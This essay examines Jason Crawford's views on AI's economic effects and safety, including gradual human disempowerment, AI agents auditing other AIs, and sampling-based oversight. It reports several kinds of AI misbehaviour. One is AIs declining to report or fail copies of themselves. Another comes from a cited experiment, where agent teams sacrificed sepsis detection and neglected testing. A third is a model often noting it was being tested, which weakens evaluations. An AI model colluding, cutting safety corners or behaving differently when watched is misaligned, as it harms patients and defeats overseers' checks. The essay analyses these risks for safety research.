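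American politicians have started to discuss public ownership, which has some support in both parties. But according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026), two proposals for a national stake in AI companies did not settle who would sit on the fund's board, whether its shares would carry votes or how a dividend would reach households. The exact value of a stake in OpenAI was also unknown, because its shares were not yet publicly traded. Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people would not stay in charge by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned everything at the start.

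### What the job figures show so far

Employment in rich countries was still broadly stable in spring 2026, according to the HSJ Chronicle (2026). The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of Americans. Its November 2025 version reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. The comparison controls for problems at individual firms, but other changes in the hiring of young office workers could still explain part of the gap.

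This is roughly what one would expect if experienced people were becoming managers of AI and companies were hiring fewer beginners. It supports Crawford's account of what senior workers will do and makes the training problem more urgent.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working time, but their pay and hours barely changed, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. The two studies can both be right, since an average over all ages can hide a drop in hiring of young workers. The Danish data also end in 2024, before companies had agents that could do a day's work by themselves.

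The labor share bears more directly on ownership. American employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of national income before depreciation. Crawford's theory predicts a large and lasting fall in this share as capital takes over from labor, but a fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. The share also falls when chipmakers earn high profits from the data center boom, even if their chips have not yet replaced any workers.

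Payroll and income data can show whether AI is displacing beginners, whether experienced workers are keeping their jobs, and whether income is moving from wages to profits. The data can't yet show whether people could live well on income from what they own, because most families still depend on wages.

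## How the economic optimism fits his view of AI's risks

Crawford's picture of humanity as a board of directors depends on people actually governing. He argues that AI will enlarge human agency only if people design it to do so and keep making the important decisions. If they do, he expects "accelerating empowerment", in which anyone could learn any subject, start any business or get a prototype of an invention, such as a combined corkscrew and lemon zester. Otherwise, he fears a world like the film *WALL-E*, where machines look after fat, complacent humans and hide the truth about their situation from them.

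Crawford uses education as an example of how AI can help or harm. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, reports that students who use ChatGPT for homework without guidance let it do the work, learn less and score lower on exams. With a teacher's guidance and good prompts, AI can greatly improve learning. Part of the problem is that a chatbot tends to do the work by default, even for students who honestly want help. AI companies can change that default, so the example supports Crawford's view that design matters. But schools can detect the problem through exams, while a company whose staff let AI do their thinking may notice only that the work gets done faster.

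People also hand over their judgment to AI voluntarily. Crawford (2026), in *Links and short notes, 2026-02-20*, shares Anthropic research that found users asking its AI what to do and accepting the answer with little resistance.

Crawford doesn't treat AI's dangers as a reason to slow down. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he lists rogue AI alongside pollution and carcinogens among the risks that come with progress, and wants people to investigate at the first hint of a problem. He calls this attitude "solutionism". He argues that there is no trade-off between safety and progress because safety is part of progress. That may be true in the long run, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to release a model this year. In his own history of the catalytic converter, carmakers first reduced emissions partly by adjusting spark timing, which made cars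 burn more fuel.

### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people control them deliberately, through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts, but more because they depend on people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, and even a dictator needs humans to staff the security forces. Culture depends on people too, since an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

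AI could weaken all of these without rebelling or seeking power. Companies would replace workers because AI was cheaper. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to their citizens, as *The Intelligence Curse* also argues. People could still strike or protest, but AI could do the strikers' jobs and help the police stop the protests. Measured economic growth could be high in both the milder and worse versions of this scenario. In the milder one, people get richer while their influence shrinks. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

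Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would only move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for their income.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Crawford can't make much use of this objection, because he also expects progress to continue without interruption. He predicts that any walls in AI research "will crumble before we run into them".

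Crawford replies to a different part of the argument, the fear that AI activity will become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. The writer Alvin Toffler had similar fears about technological change in 1965. Crawford's answer to both is that technology speeds up change but also helps people deal with it. AI can digest information, model threats, run scenarios and explain the law, which is already incomprehensible to anyone without legal training or the money for a lawyer.

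Crawford also argues that people can be safe from a system without understanding it completely. In a January 2026 essay on complex systems in The Roots of Progress, he notes that nobody can predict the next flood, but engineers can estimate how high a hundred-year flood would be and build a levee higher than that.

This reply answers the problem of complexity well. A tenant with an AI lawyer will understand her lease better than a tenant without one. But she could understand a new housing law perfectly and still have no way to make the government change it. The reply doesn't address the loss of bargaining power, which is the argument's main point.

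The levee is also an imperfect comparison because companies, unlike water, look for loopholes. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to try harder the more money a restriction costs them. Infectious disease, another example in Crawford's essay, is a better comparison. Germs evolve, yet sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics have reduced deaths by orders of magnitude. But states that needed healthy workers and soldiers had their own reasons to fight disease, and AI might remove reasons like these.

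The two sides agree on some remedies. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests, along with required human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### AIs that check other AIs

Crawford wants people to question their AIs, check facts for themselves and replace models that do badly. AIs that act on their own would file regular reports and face audits. They would also report any person or manager AI that gave them a dangerous or unethical task. The police would deal with rogue humans and rogue AIs.

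AIs would do much of the checking. One could write code and another test it, or several could answer the same question and debate their answers before a panel of AI judges. Crawford thinks this would be cheap enough that every reference in every published paper could be verified. But he also thinks an AI may refuse to report a copy of itself, or to fail it in an audit. He therefore wants many different models in use, so that a dominant one doesn't become a single point of failure.

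Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested some checks of this kind in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave the same jobs to a single Claude agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

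Nobody could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody else, the cost would be

27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500

or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams gave up more safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second job, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. How one agent behaves is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave.

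The researchers then required a reviewer's approval for each programmer's work. They tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis job, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

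Diffusion of responsibility seems to explain much of the problem. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis job but only 16 percent on the recommender, where the result could be due to chance.

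The experiment counts against the idea that adding more AI reviewers is enough. It supports a version of Crawford's proposal, since the safety lead was also an AI checking other AIs. The safety lead had a clear responsibility and the power to act, and an AI auditor would need both. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test model diversity, because every team ran on copies of one Claude model. Mixing models might reduce collusion, but a mixed team could still neglect a problem that each member considered someone else's.

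Audits can also be inconclusive. In his February digest, Crawford noted that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had seen no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that its good behavior was weak evidence of alignment.

Crawford's favorite example of a testing organization, Underwriters Laboratories, didn't have this problem. American fire insurers sponsored it in the 1890s after faulty electrical products caused a wave of fires. When its staff tested a cheap toaster, flames enveloped it within six minutes, and being in a laboratory could not have made the toaster work any better. The organization also bought goods on the open market instead of relying on samples from manufacturers. AI auditors could similarly examine records of what a model did in ordinary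 use.

AI auditors would still need to know what to look for. Crawford recounts that the United States required safety tests for new drugs in 1938, but government scientists took about two decades to work out how to do them properly. A law could similarly require AI audits years before auditors know how to do them properly.

### City fires and second chances

Crawford doesn't expect any one of these safeguards to be enough. In *No silver bullet*, published in The Roots of Progress, he asks how cities stopped burning down. Boston alone had great fires in 1711, 1760, 1787 and 1872. Steam pumps could throw more water than hand pumps, but they needed hydrants, and the hydrants needed bigger water systems. Professional fire departments replaced rowdy volunteers. The telegraph and telephone alerted them sooner, and automatic sprinklers could start fighting a fire before anyone arrived. Electric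 light replaced open flames, though it increased the risk of fire until wiring improved. Building codes and the switch to brick, stone and concrete left less to burn. By the early 1900s, advanced societies had mostly stopped fires from spreading over many blocks.

He expects AI safety to develop in the same way, and criticizes people in the field who dismiss any measure that couldn't withstand the most powerful AI imaginable. Simple arithmetic supports him. If five safeguards each stop half of all dangerous actions and fail independently, only one action in 32 gets past all five. But if all five depend on copies of the same model and fail together, half get through. Crawford's approach to safety therefore works much better with the model diversity he calls for.

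He also gives his opponents' reasons: half-measures can create a false sense of security, weaknesses often stay hidden until a disaster, and the disaster may be too catastrophic to learn from. The history of fire safety doesn't address the last point, because cities survived their fires and could rebuild. After deadly fires at the Iroquois Theatre in 1903 and the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in 1911, they learned to provide enough exits and keep the doors unlocked. Kulveit and colleagues think a gradual loss of human influence might be irreversible, because it would weaken the means societies use to correct their mistakes.

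Learning by accumulation works best for dangers that first appear on a small scale, such as buggy code or fraud. Crawford thinks people have underrated AI failures that resemble industrial accidents, but he is no less worried than before about the older fear that a capable AI will pursue the wrong goal. Partial measures are still worth having because they reduce the chance of such a disaster, but people might not get to improve them after one happens. Progress on fire safety was also slow. The fire hose dates from the late 1600s, but cities didn't have fires largely under control until more than two hundred years later.

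### Growth at the speed of review

Crawford's safeguards take human time, but his hopes for growth depend on needing less of it. He wants people to take responsibility for ultimate decisions. His own coding projects could advance only "at the speed of my own review and decision-making", a speed he called amazing, but relying on human review in the same way across a whole economy would limit growth.

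Suppose a project takes ten hours of work by AI agents and one hour of human review. If the agents become ten times faster, the total falls from 11 hours to 2. However good the agents get, the total can't fall below the one hour of review. With fast enough agents, a company that skipped the review could finish almost at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict oversight to lose out to competitors.

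Crawford's way out is the step from management to governance, in which people would audit results instead of approving each piece of work. Random sampling shows how much this could achieve. If a fraction p of an AI's decisions are bad and auditors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad decision is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one decision in a hundred is bad, checking 300 decisions gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad one. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so the same auditors could watch an AI that made a thousand times as many. This kind of oversight would let the economy grow without a matching increase in human labor. A law that made people check a fixed share of all decisions would make output depend on human labor again.

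Sampling is unlikely to catch rare disasters. If one decision in a million is catastrophic, 300 checks have about a 0.03 percent chance of finding one, and an audit after the event may come too late anyway. People would have to review the most dangerous decisions in advance and accept the delay. Most of the economy could still grow quickly if the list of such decisions stayed short and competitors had to follow the same rules. Crawford doesn't say which decisions would count as "ultimate".

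Audits of individual AIs could also miss gradual disempowerment. A thousand companies might each have sensible reasons to replace their staff with AIs that pass every audit, while workers as a group lost their bargaining power. Detecting this would require measuring the whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws. Voters and owners would then need enough remaining power to act on the figures.
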